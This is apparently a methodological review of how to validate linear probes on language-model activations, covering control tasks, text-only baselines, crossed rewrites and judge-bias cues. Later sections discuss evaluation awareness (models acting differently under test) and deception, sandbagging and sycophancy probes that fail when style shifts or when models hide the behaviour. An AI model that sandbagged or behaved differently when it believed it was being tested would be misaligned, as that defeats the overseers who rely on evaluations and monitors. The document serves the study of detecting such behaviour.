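Hewitt and Liang assumed that control accuracy reflects the probe alone, since random tags can't be in the representation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by randomizing GPT-2's weights. A logistic regression probe's control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and a multilayer probe's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. The probes were no less flexible, so control accuracy must also depend on how easily a probe can identify the word from its activations.

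The problem is clearest for the prompting method that Li and colleagues proposed. They trained a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input, so that GPT-2 itself produced the tag. This method had a selectivity of only 19.8 points, compared with 40.8 for logistic regression, which suggests that it learned much of the task on its own. But by the test with the reset GPT-2, it learned the least on its own. It tagged just 13.1% of words correctly, barely more than the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, while logistic regression tagged 38.8% correctly.

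Selectivity can be negative even for a property that the activations contain. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found this for the length and depth of grammatical links between words. These properties depend mostly on context, while the control labels depend only on the word, which is easier to read from the activations. Low selectivity can therefore result from either a flexible probe or activations that make the control labels easy to recover. Reports of selectivity should include both the real and control accuracies.

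### Shuffled labels on whole texts

A formality probe usually receives one activation per answer, and the test answers don't appear in the training data. If the researcher creates the control task by shuffling labels among the answers, the test labels are unrelated to anything the probe learned. Control accuracy on balanced data is then 50% on average, however well the probe can memorise, so the control task can't detect memorisation. A probe with 95% accuracy has a selectivity of 45 points, which is just its accuracy minus chance.

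Several studies nevertheless treat chance-level accuracy with shuffled labels as support for their probes. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to distinguish three states of the evidence supplied with a question. The probes reached accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91, compared with an average of 0.332 when the labels were shuffled. The paper concludes that the probes depend on meaningful labels and don't just separate arbitrary classes. But shuffled labels always give an accuracy of about one third in a balanced three-way task without leaks. The comparison confirms that the labels are related to something in the activations, but above-chance accuracy on new examples had already shown this.

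*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) divides the difference between task and control accuracy by the control accuracy, and treats values above 0.5 as evidence of "genuine" linguistic patterns rather than surface correlations. On a balanced two-way task, a control with shuffled labels has about 50% accuracy, so any probe with more than 75% accuracy passes this test. A formality probe that detects only length would pass on data in which formal texts are longer.

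The confusion may come partly from how people summarise the method. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but they leave out the rule that every occurrence of a word gets the same label. They take high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", although they also warn that a probe may detect a feature that only correlates with the property.

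The same effect can push selectivity above the real probe's score. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, some probes predicted properties of short word sequences, and no sequence appeared in both the training and test sets. Memorizing training sequences therefore could not help the control probes on the test set. They did worse than always predicting the average, so their R² was negative, and subtracting it made the selectivity higher than the real probe's R².

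*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses probes that count the characters in words. It argues that because the test words never occur in training, the probes can't memorise them and control tasks don't apply. This is right about whole words, but answers to a judging prompt share topics, templates and stock phrases, and a probe can memorise labels for those.

Shuffling the labels still has two modest uses. It gives the spread of scores that a probe can reach by chance, which Li and Kim needed for their significance test. It can also expose coding mistakes. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, requires a run with random labels because above-chance results there point to a leak, usually in how the researcher rescaled the activations or split the data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels only to check that labels and activations are associated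 at all, and tests for the effect of surface wording with a separate baseline.

Shuffling the labels doesn't detect every leak between the training and test sets. If one formal rewrite of an answer is in the training set and another is in the test set, shuffling gives them independent labels, so the control's accuracy stays at chance despite the leak. Giving all versions of an answer the same random label would expose it.

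### Random labels that recur

To measure memorising in whole texts, the researcher has to attach the random labels to something that occurs in both the training and the test set. Suppose a dataset has 40 templates with 50 answers each. The researcher tosses a coin for each template, gives all 50 answers the resulting label, and puts some answers from every template in each set. A probe can then beat chance on new answers only by recognising the template and remembering its label, just as Hewitt and Liang's probes had to recognise the word. Labels can be assigned by topic in the same way. Assigning them by source doesn't measure memorising if the data is split properly, because no source is then in both sets and the control tests only for leaks between them.

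The closest published example is *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which trained probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict success. Some positions in the reasoning had higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label. A second shuffled the real labels within each position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. Probes trained on the real labels beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

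Shuffling within groups would suit a cue probe well. Suppose 90% of the answers in template A are formal and 10% of those in template B, and the two templates are equally common. A probe that recognises only the template scores 90%. If the real probe scores 95%, an ordinary shuffle gives a selectivity of about 45 points, because the control probe scores about 50%. A shuffle within each template leaves the control probe near 90%, which reduces the selectivity to about 5 points.

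A control task with fixed random labels measures only how well a probe memorises, so it can't detect a confound. If every formal text in the data is long and every casual text is short, a formality probe and a length probe score equally well, say 98%. The control assigns labels to templates at random, so neither formality nor length helps predict them. If both probes reach 60% on the control by memorising templates, both have a selectivity of 38 points. Selectivity therefore can't show whether a probe trained on the real labels relied on formality or length.

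Shuffling labels within groups of texts of similar length is a better control, because it preserves the relationship between length and label. But the researcher has to suspect in advance that length matters, and both labels must occur in each group. If all the long texts are formal, shuffling their labels changes nothing, and selectivity falls to zero whether the probe detects formality or length. Only new texts can then separate the two, such as rewrites that vary formality and length independently.

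### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the real labels, using features of the text instead of the model's activations. The most common one fits a logistic regression to TF-IDF features, which are word counts scaled down for words that occur in most texts. Like the probe, it compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but it sums over these features instead of the entries of an activation.

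Pimentel and colleagues give the theoretical counterpart. They define the gain of a representation R over a reduced version c(R) as

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

and let c remove the context, leaving only the identity of the word. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT gave a higher estimate than such a control in only five of eleven languages, so most of what a tagging probe needs is in the words themselves. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representation are equivalent, but only if the control is random. Word counts aren't random, so a text-only baseline can reveal something that random labels can't, namely how far ordinary surface features predict the real labels.

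A probe usually needs to be compared with more than one text-only baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe prompts, tests baselines that use single words, single words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or the number of characters alone. It uses the same data split for these as for the probe and takes the best one as the baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets a rule that only the margin between a probe's best accuracy and that of the strongest baseline counts as evidence about the model. That baseline may be a text classifier or simply the most common label.

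Four other studies show how large the margin can be:

- *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) classified texts into ten emotions.
- *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) detected sentiment with a probe transferred from another model.
- *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* used 903 synthetic prompts that mention a person's demographic group, and tested whether a probe could tell an incidental mention from one that subtly bears on the decision. The test prompts came from a different text generator than the training prompts.
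- Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, classified requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need a calculation or similar step, and whether they change anything in the world. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right.

| Study | Measure | Probe | Best text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Encoding to Generation* | Accuracy | 63.6% | 54.6% |
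| *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | AUROC | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* | AUROC | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Choo and colleagues, main test | Accuracy | 92.5–94.8% | 86.0% |
| Choo and colleagues, misleading wording | Accuracy | 58.2–62.3% | 38.6% |

In the emotion study, the size of the probe's lead depended heavily on the baseline. The probe led by 53 points when compared with chance (10%) or shuffled labels (10.6%), but by only 9 when compared with word counts. A probe on the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, scored 54.5%, almost the same as word counts, so the 9 points are a fair estimate of how much the model's layers made emotion easier for a probe to read.

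A sentence embedding is a single vector that a separate model produces from a text. Embeddings can capture meaning and word order, but they were sometimes a weaker baseline than simpler text features. In the study of demographic prompts, they had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, compared with 0.82 for word counts. Choo and colleagues found embeddings slightly worse than character and word sequences on their main test. A study that reports only an embedding baseline may therefore overstate the probe's lead.

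The test with misleading wording is the most informative comparison in the table. Choo and colleagues had a language model write 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. One asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock", which sounds like a query to a live inventory, but the request includes the number. On the requests that were misleading about calculation, word counts were right only 44% of the time, below chance, while the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was right 67% of the time. The probes' overall accuracy still dropped by 30 to 34 points from the main test, so they too seem to rely partly on surface wording. A similar test for a formality probe could use formal letters that quote slang, and casual messages full of long Latinate words.

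#### Reading a gap

A gap over the baseline shows that the labels are easier to predict from the activations than from the chosen text features, but the extra information may not be about the cue. If formal answers in the data are also better argued, a probe may detect the quality of the argument, which word counts capture poorly, and this confound will widen the gap. The gap also doesn't show that the information is absent from the text, because by Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, a strong enough text classifier could always close the gap.

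The baseline must also be given everything that the activation could reflect. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that its probes beat word counts only modestly before the model had reasoned about the input, but clearly afterwards, and concluded that reasoning adds information about the decision. But its text classifier received only the prompt, so some of the later gap may come from words in the reasoning. The same problem arises when a judge writes an explanation before its score, so a fair baseline for a probe on the score token would include the explanation in its input.

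A probe can outperform a text-only baseline simply because the baseline was poorly trained. For toxicity, the text classifier in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. Braun studied a related problem in probes that test whether a model saw a benchmark's questions in training. In simulations where the model had not seen them, Braun applied a test based on the probe's lead over the baseline. It raised a false alarm 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features, as many as the activations, and 99% of the time when the baseline had 1,200. With more weights to estimate from the same number of texts, the larger baseline was 57% accurate, compared with 65% for the smaller one. A baseline built on character sequences can easily have far more than 1,200 features.

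Braun avoided this by testing how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, which cancels out the baseline. Braun also corrected for the change that surface differences alone would cause. On real models, this correction was noisier than the result it was correcting. The p-value of the only significant finding rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once the test included that noise. The gap between a probe's accuracy and a baseline's is also a difference between two estimates, so it needs its own confidence interval.

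#### Reading a tie

If the text-only baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has done more than encode the words. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes that identify the type of each reasoning step beat text classifiers overall on all three models, but the text classifier was slightly ahead for steps that break a problem into parts. Those steps use stock expressions that word counts detect easily.

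Probes and text-only classifiers can be expected to tie on stylistic cues. Contractions, slang and long words are part of what formality means, and word counts pick them up directly. When a researcher creates templating by inserting a fixed sentence, a classifier that searches for that sentence is always right, so no probe can beat it. Even when the two tie, the judge's activations may represent formality clearly and its verdict may depend on it. Accuracy can't show whether the judge uses the cue, so finding out requires an intervention. If the goal is only to flag formal answers, a tie is a reason to use the text classifier, which takes less compute and doesn't need access to the judge's activations.

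### When the cue is rare

Most probe tests use equal numbers of texts with and without the cue. In use, the cue may be rare, and then even an accurate probe mostly raises false alarms. Suppose a probe for a stock opening sentence flags 95% of the answers that have it and 5% of those that don't, and the opening occurs in 2% of answers. Of 10,000 answers:

- 200 have the opening, and the probe flags 190 of them.
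- 9,800 don't, and the probe flags 490 of them.

Suppose a cue appears in 200 of 10,000 answers, and a probe correctly classifies 95% of the answers with the cue and 95% of those without it. The probe flags 680 answers, of which 190 have the cue, so its precision (the share of flagged answers that have the cue) is about 28%. On a balanced test set, its precision would be 95%. Its accuracy is 95% in both cases, but with the rare cue, a probe that never flags anything would be 98% accurate.

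AUROC doesn't reveal the problem, because it doesn't depend on how common the cue is. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, its AUROC is 0.99. A higher threshold that flags only 0.5% of answers without the opening would raise precision to about 76%, but the probe would then miss about a quarter of the answers that have it. Checking such a low false-positive rate also takes thousands of answers without the opening, since 100 would produce an average of only 0.5 false positives.

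The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, is more sensitive to how rare positive examples are. It summarises precision over all thresholds, and its chance level is the share of positive examples, instead of 0.5 as for AUROC. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* reports an average AUROC of 0.916 and an average AUPRC of 0.769 for its probes in one part of the reasoning, where a fifth of the examples were positive. AUPRC still depends on the share of positives in the test set, so it too can mislead if the cue is rarer when the probe is used.

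### What to report

Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks, simple probes, results for all layers, and repetition over random seeds and data splits, as well as causal tests. Their list of standards includes neither a text-only baseline nor the prevalence of the cue. A report on a cue probe should give at least these figures:

- accuracy and AUROC on new source texts, with the spread over seeds and splits, the share of the commoner label, and the number of layers and token positions tried
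- the same measures for length alone, word counts, character sequences and sentence embeddings, using the same splits and labels, with a confidence interval for the probe's lead over the best of them
- the score of a probe on the token embeddings, before the first layer
- control accuracy with random labels fixed per template or topic, next to the selectivity, and a statement of how the labels were assigned
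- accuracy with fully shuffled labels, as a check for leaks
- accuracy on texts whose wording suggests the wrong label, for the probe and the baselines
- the true-positive and false-positive rates at the chosen threshold, and the precision they imply at the prevalence expected in use

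## Crossed rewrites: does the probe detect the cue or something that goes with it?

A language model that rewrites informal answers in formal language may also give most of them the same stock opening. High accuracy on new answers from the same rewriter then doesn't show whether a probe detects the formality or the stock opening. A crossed design can show which, because it includes combinations that are rare or missing in the training data, such as formal answers without the stock opening.

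### A formality probe that detects templating

Suppose a test set has 500 formal and 500 informal answers, and 450 of the formal ones and 50 of the informal ones are templated. A probe that detects only templating labels the templated answers formal and the rest informal, so it is right about 900 of the 1,000, an accuracy of 90%. On a crossed set, with equal numbers of answers in all four cells (formal or informal, with or without a template), its accuracy is 50%. On the two mismatched cells alone (formal without a template, informal with one), it is 0%. A probe that detects only formality scores 100% on all three sets.

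Training usually produces a mixture of the two. For the difference of class means, the mixture is easy to work out. Let f be the change that formality makes to the activation and t the change that templating makes, and assume that the two changes simply add up. If c is the average activation of an informal answer without a template, the class means are

μ₁ = c + f + 0.9t (formal) and μ₀ = c + 0.1t (informal),

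so the probe's direction is

w = μ₁ − μ₀ = f + 0.8t.

Suppose f and t are at right angles, f has length 1 and t has length 3. Then w has length √(1² + 2.4²) = 2.6. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine is 1/2.6 = 0.38 between w and f and 2.4/2.6 = 0.92 between w and t, so the supposed formality direction mostly measures templating.

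The table gives the average score w·h in each cell, measured from c. The threshold halfway between the class means is 4.1.

| Cell | Share of training data | Average score | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, templated | 45% | 8.2 | Formal |
| Formal, untemplated | 5% | 1.0 | Informal |
| Informal, templated | 5% | 7.2 | Formal |
| Informal, untemplated | 45% | 0 | Informal |

If answers within a cell don't vary, this probe classifies every answer the same way a pure templating probe would, even though formality raises its score by 1. Its AUROC is 0.99 on the training mix and 0 on the mismatched cells.

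A probe can be accurate even when the activations contain no trace of the cue. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a test in which the representation lacked the concept the probe was meant to detect but contained a different feature. When the two were uncorrelated in the data, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, as it should be. Accuracy rose as the correlation grew stronger.

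### Balancing the cells

If p₁ is the share of formal answers with a template and p₀ the share of informal ones, the direction is

w = f + (p₁ − p₀)t.

When a template appears in the same share of both groups, t drops out and w = f. This holds at 20% as well as at 50%, although small cells make the averages noisier.

Balancing the cells gives the right direction, but the scores can still depend on templating if f and t are not at right angles. If the cosine between them is 0.3, a template raises the score w·h by 1 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, almost as much as formality does. LDA can correct for this because templating now varies within each class.

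On the unbalanced data, LDA corrects only part of the error. If the activations also vary randomly with variance 1 in every direction, LDA raises the cosine with formality from 0.38 to 0.60. This correction relies on the 10% of answers in the mismatched cells.

Formality may also change the activations differently in templated and untemplated answers. The balanced direction is then an average of two directions and may detect formality poorly in both groups. To check this, a researcher can fit one probe to the templated answers and another to the untemplated ones, then compare their directions.

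### Do probes for tests detect benchmarks?

The best evidence that this confusion happens in practice comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user. Test results are misleading if a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, so several groups have trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Test prompts often have a fixed format, such as multiple choice, that users' prompts usually lack, so a probe could be detecting the format instead.

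Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B from six datasets. The probe they chose was built from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". Its direction was the difference between the average activations at the two answers. It had an AUROC of 0.816 on a set of 400 test and user prompts, though they had also used prompts from this set to choose the layer.

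They compared the probe with three controls. Random directions at the same layer had an AUROC of 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe detected meaningful features and not spurious correlations. They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts for testing deception. It classified as tests all the insider-trading prompts, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-plays and 37% of a set of short scenarios about lying. They took this as a sign that current safety tests look artificial to models.

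The controls make it unlikely that prompt length or special characters alone explain the result, but they don't control for word choice. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts from the same 400 prompts and got an AUROC of 0.993. The most useful words included "choice" and "choices" for test prompts and "write" and "message" for user prompts. The test prompts in this set are synthetic multiple-choice questions, so any direction that responds to that format will separate them from the user prompts.

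This means that the test set can't distinguish a probe that detects tests from one that detects multiple-choice questions. Nguyen and colleagues themselves noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that the probe reacted to users' maths questions as if they came from a benchmark. Word counts don't necessarily beat the probe, though, because, as Noël points out, the word classifier learned from the test set's labels and the probe did not.

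The confound here is in the test data, because both members of each training pair contained the same question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) has the same problem. It builds probes from 16 pairs of prompts, with phrases such as "You are talking to a real user:" in one half and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" in the other. It then tests whether the probes can distinguish user prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. In each of six models, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. Matched training pairs keep templating out of the difference of means, but scores along that direction can still vary with templating, as in the example with a cosine of 0.3. If templating and the label go together in the test set, that variation would look like success.

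#### The crossed test

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the purpose of a prompt with its format:

| | Benchmark format | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual |
| Real use | ShareGPT prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | Original ShareGPT prompts |

The benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K cover general knowledge, school science and maths word problems, respectively. MuTual tests reasoning about dialogues, and ShareGPT is a collection of users' conversations with chatbots.

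The first probe followed standard practice and was a logistic regression on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B. It was trained only on benchmark questions and original ShareGPT prompts. These two cells differ in both purpose and format, so purpose and format were completely confounded in the training data.

The benchmark questions were also longer than the ShareGPT prompts, with a median of 248 characters compared with 113. Devbunova therefore divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew as many ShareGPT prompts from each band as there were questions in it. This left 1,076 prompts in each set, with similar lengths across the two sets.

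The language model DeepSeek-V3 produced the reformatted prompts. It sorted the ShareGPT prompts by the kind of reasoning they required, then rewrote the suitable ones as multiple-choice questions or word problems, with instructions to preserve the task and not to mention a test. Some rewrites contained an answer, for example in a filled-in "Answer:" field, and these leaked answers hid part of the effect of format. The probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94–95% afterwards.

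A second probe was trained on all four cells, which removed most of the correlation between format and purpose from its training data. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24. A perfect probe would score 100% in the first two columns and 0% in the last two.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | Original chat prompts | Reformatted chat prompts |
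|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The two-cell probe's predictions matched the format almost perfectly. It classified 94.5% of the reformatted chat prompts as tests and none of the free-form dialogue lines. Results at the other layers were nearly the same.

A further experiment separated benchmark format from formality. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat prompts in a formal, impersonal tone but left them free-form, and the two-cell probe classified almost none of them as tests. When the rewrites were both formal and in benchmark format, it classified 88–91% as tests, slightly fewer than with the format alone. Benchmark questions tend to be more formal than chat prompts, so a researcher with only the original two cells could have mistaken this for a formality direction.

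The formal tone may still have moved the probe's scores. In the worked example, formality raises the score by 1, but formal answers without a template stay well below the threshold of 4.1, so the probe classifies none of them as formal. Average scores would reveal such a shift even when the percentage above the threshold can hide it. The experiment also doesn't show whether Llama-3.1-8B represents formality along some other direction.

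#### Purpose or source?

The four-cell probe misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted prompts, and Devbunova concludes that it learned the underlying difference between tests and real use. But all the real-use prompts came from ShareGPT and none of the test prompts did, so a probe that simply detected ShareGPT's typical topics could have produced much the same results.

The perfect score on the dialogue lines supports this suspicion. The opening line of a dialogue gives little sign that it belongs to a test, so the probe may have just recognised MuTual. Devbunova calls these lines a proxy for conversational tests. The lines were also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the two cells used for the first probe. Since both versions of a ShareGPT prompt had the same label, the probe could also have scored well by memorising the topic if one version was in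 the training set and the other in the test set.

Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, as a test. We might expect a probe that detected tests in general to flag at least some of them, although a bare harmful request can look just like real use. A clearer check would be to apply the four-cell probe to new sources, such as WildChat prompts in both formats and free-form questions from another benchmark.

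The problem is worse when each label has its own source, because later analysis can't separate the label from the source. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive problems from three different benchmarks, one for each type. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After subtracting the part of the activations that could be predicted from source, number of answer options and response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance.

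They conclude that format explains the entire separation. But each source has only one label, so subtracting the effect of source also removes any difference between the average activations for the three types of reasoning. Accuracy would probably have fallen to chance even if the probe had detected reasoning. Deciding between the two explanations would require problems of different types in the same format and from the same source.

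### Deception probes in eight styles

In Devbunova's experiment, the probe detected a stylistic property instead of its intended target. A probe can also fail just because the style of a text differs from that of its training data. Kumar (2026) tested this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, using deception probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a deliberately false answer. Linear probes on the last token of the answer separated the two sets of answers with AUROCs of at least 0.998.

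Kumar then added a style instruction to both prompts, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." The other styles were Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. For each style, the original probe had to separate 200 honest from 200 deceptive answers. These are its AUROCs:

| Model | No added style | Formal academic | Slang | Average of eight styles |
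|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.681 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 1.000 | 0.771 | 0.823 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.592 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 0.993 | 0.482 | 0.476 | 0.485 |

Each AUROC compares honest and deceptive answers in the same style, so changing the threshold would not have improved it. The two groups overlapped much more than before along the probe's direction, and they overlapped completely in the largest model. Kumar suggests that the probes relied on small differences in style between ordinary honest and deceptive answers. Larger models follow the style instruction more closely, which removes those differences. This explanation fits the decline from 4B to 27B, but not the 1B model, which followed the instructions poorly and still lost more AUROC than the 4B model.

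#### Did training on more styles help?

Kumar retrained the 4B and 27B probes with additional answers in the pirate, formal academic, robotic and poetic styles and tested them on the other four styles. Average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for 4B and 0.983 for 27B. The earlier average for 27B was 0.485, so this looks like an almost complete recovery, and Kumar concludes that the collapse was an artefact of narrow training data.

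However, the new experiment also included probes trained without the extra styles, and these already reached 0.916 and 0.921 on the same four unseen styles, so the extra training added only about 0.06. It helped most with sarcasm, where the AUROC rose from about 0.80 to 0.93. Most of the apparent recovery in the 27B model seems to come from using layer 34 in the second experiment instead of layer 27. For the 4B model, the probe without extra styles averaged 0.78 on these four styles in the first experiment and 0.92 in the second, and the paper does not explain the difference.

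In the 27B model, probes at both layers were almost perfect on answers without an added style, so an ordinary development set could not have shown which layer was more robust. A researcher who wants a probe that works across styles should therefore include several styles in the development set and keep others for the final test.

Even the retrained probes may not detect deception. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes for the 4B and 27B models separated these cases from honest answers just as well as they separated real lies. Kumar takes this as evidence that the probes probably detect the instruction to deceive. The crossed design can't rule this out because it tests only for confounding by style, and the supposedly deceptive answers followed that instruction in every style.

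### When relying on the text is a fault

A probe for deception is useful mainly if it can detect something that the text doesn't reveal. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested whether probes can do this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Some inputs contained direct evidence of the behaviour, such as a system prompt that asked for it or reasoning in which the model mentioned it. Removing that evidence lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

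They also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the bias probe had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered data, and the sandbagging probe had 0.51, compared with 0.89. Without explicit evidence in the text, the sandbagging probe was little better than chance. A monitor that only reads the text could have found such evidence too, so the probe offered little extra.

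*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, while 0.10 means that the probe ranked harmless requests above malicious ones about 90% of the time, so reversing its output would make it a good detector. The remaining text evidently still correlated with the label, but in the opposite direction. The paper proposes training on pairs of harmless and malicious requests that share a vocabulary, and reports better results in a small pilot.

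A formality probe is expected to rely on the text, because words and grammar make an answer formal. Its score should change if someone replaces all the slang and contractions. The probe would be faulty if it relied on the wrong parts of the text, such as a stock opening or a list of options.

A researcher can adapt the removal test to distinguish the cue from a suspected confound. They change the features that define the cue, such as contractions and slang, and check that the score moves. Separately, they remove the confound, such as the stock opening, and check that the score stays the same. Each removal should have a control that deletes or replaces the same amount of unrelated text, because damage to the text may also change the activations.

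### Testing a cue probe

The following procedure combines these tests for a formality probe on a judge.

1. **List the confounds.** Compare the formal and informal training texts for length, templates, punctuation, source, rewriter and correctness. Anything that differs between them is a candidate for crossing. The text-only baselines can suggest more, because their largest weights often point to words that have nothing to do with formality.

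2. **Write every combination.** With formality and templating, each source answer needs four versions, and with length as a third factor it needs eight. The same rewriter should produce all of them, including the informal ones without a template. Some combinations may be unnatural, such as a multiple-choice question full of slang, and the probe may react to the oddness. Several templates, some of them loose enough for informal text, reduce this risk.

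3. **Check the rewrites.** Besides the usual checks of meaning and fluency, raters should confirm that adding a template leaves the formality of each version unchanged. Kumar's 1B model shows that a model may not follow a style instruction, and Devbunova's leaked answers show that a rewrite can add content that changes the result.

4. **Hold out sources, rewriters and wordings.** The final test should use source answers, templates and a rewriter that the probe has never seen. All of Devbunova's rewrites came from DeepSeek-V3, so a probe trained on them could have learned that model's habits.

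5. **Train on the crossed data and on the original data.** If the crossed probe does much better on the mismatched cells, the original one probably relied on the confound. The cosine between their directions shows how far the confound had turned the probe.

Noël gives the best evidence for varying the wordings. The study paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, using the same tasks throughout, which gave 36 directions per model. Directions built with the same wordings but different halves of the tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built with different wordings and the same tasks. A single task was enough to recover a wording's direction almost exactly, at a cosine of 0.99.

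More texts with the same wording would therefore have made the direction more precise without making it more general. The choice of wording even determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of tests. Across the 36 combinations, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison of models needs about nine or ten wordings. That estimate may not carry over to formality probes, but results from only one stock opening can't establish that a probe detects templating in general.

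The results should include the accuracy, the average score and the number of texts for every cell. If s₁₁ is the average score of formal templated texts, s₁₀ of formal untemplated ones, s₀₁ of informal templated ones and s₀₀ of informal untemplated ones, then

formality effect = ½[(s₁₁ − s₀₁) + (s₁₀ − s₀₀)],

templating effect = ½[(s₁₁ − s₁₀) + (s₀₁ − s₀₀)].

In the worked example, these are 1 and 7.2. A good formality probe has a large formality effect and a templating effect near zero, and the two differences inside each pair of brackets should be similar. The AUROC should compare formal with informal texts separately within the templated and untemplated groups, so that a shift caused by the template doesn't distort it. At 90% accuracy, a cell with 100 texts has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so detecting small differences between cells requires several hundred texts in each.

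A single average over the cells can hide what a probe detects. Devbunova's two-cell probe correctly classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions, none of the dialogue lines, all of the original chat prompts and 5.5% of the reformatted ones. Its average accuracy over the four cells was 51%, close to guessing, even though it detected the format almost perfectly.

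## Cue detection and score prediction inside judges

A probe that passes a crossed test detects formality, but the judge may still ignore formality when it scores an answer. Checking this requires the judge's scores as well as its activations. Xu and colleagues collected both for seven cues, which makes their study the fullest comparison so far between detecting a cue and predicting its effect on a score.

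### Seven cues and their effect on scores

Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, which cover maths, science, medicine, common sense and social reasoning. For each of the 4,500 questions, they picked one of six language models at random to write an answer. They then gave every answer a favourable and an unfavourable version of each cue, making 63,000 cued answers. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. For three of the judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, Xu and colleagues also recorded the activations at the last token before the score.

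The table gives the average change in score for Llama-3.1-8B, whose mean score without any cue was 5.84.

| Cue | Form | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Fixed label | "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| Bandwagon | Fixed note | 96% of reviewers rated it highly | −0.46 | 19% of reviewers rated it highly | −1.56 |
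| Refinement | Fixed note | Professionally revised | +0.77 | Raw AI output, never reviewed | −0.57 |
| Diversity | Fixed note | Written by an LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | Written by a known extremist | −0.94 |
| Authority | Inserted citations | A named reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 |
| Verbosity | Rewritten prose | Longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
| Sentiment | Rewritten prose | Neutral and scholarly | +0.17 | Emotional | −0.07 |

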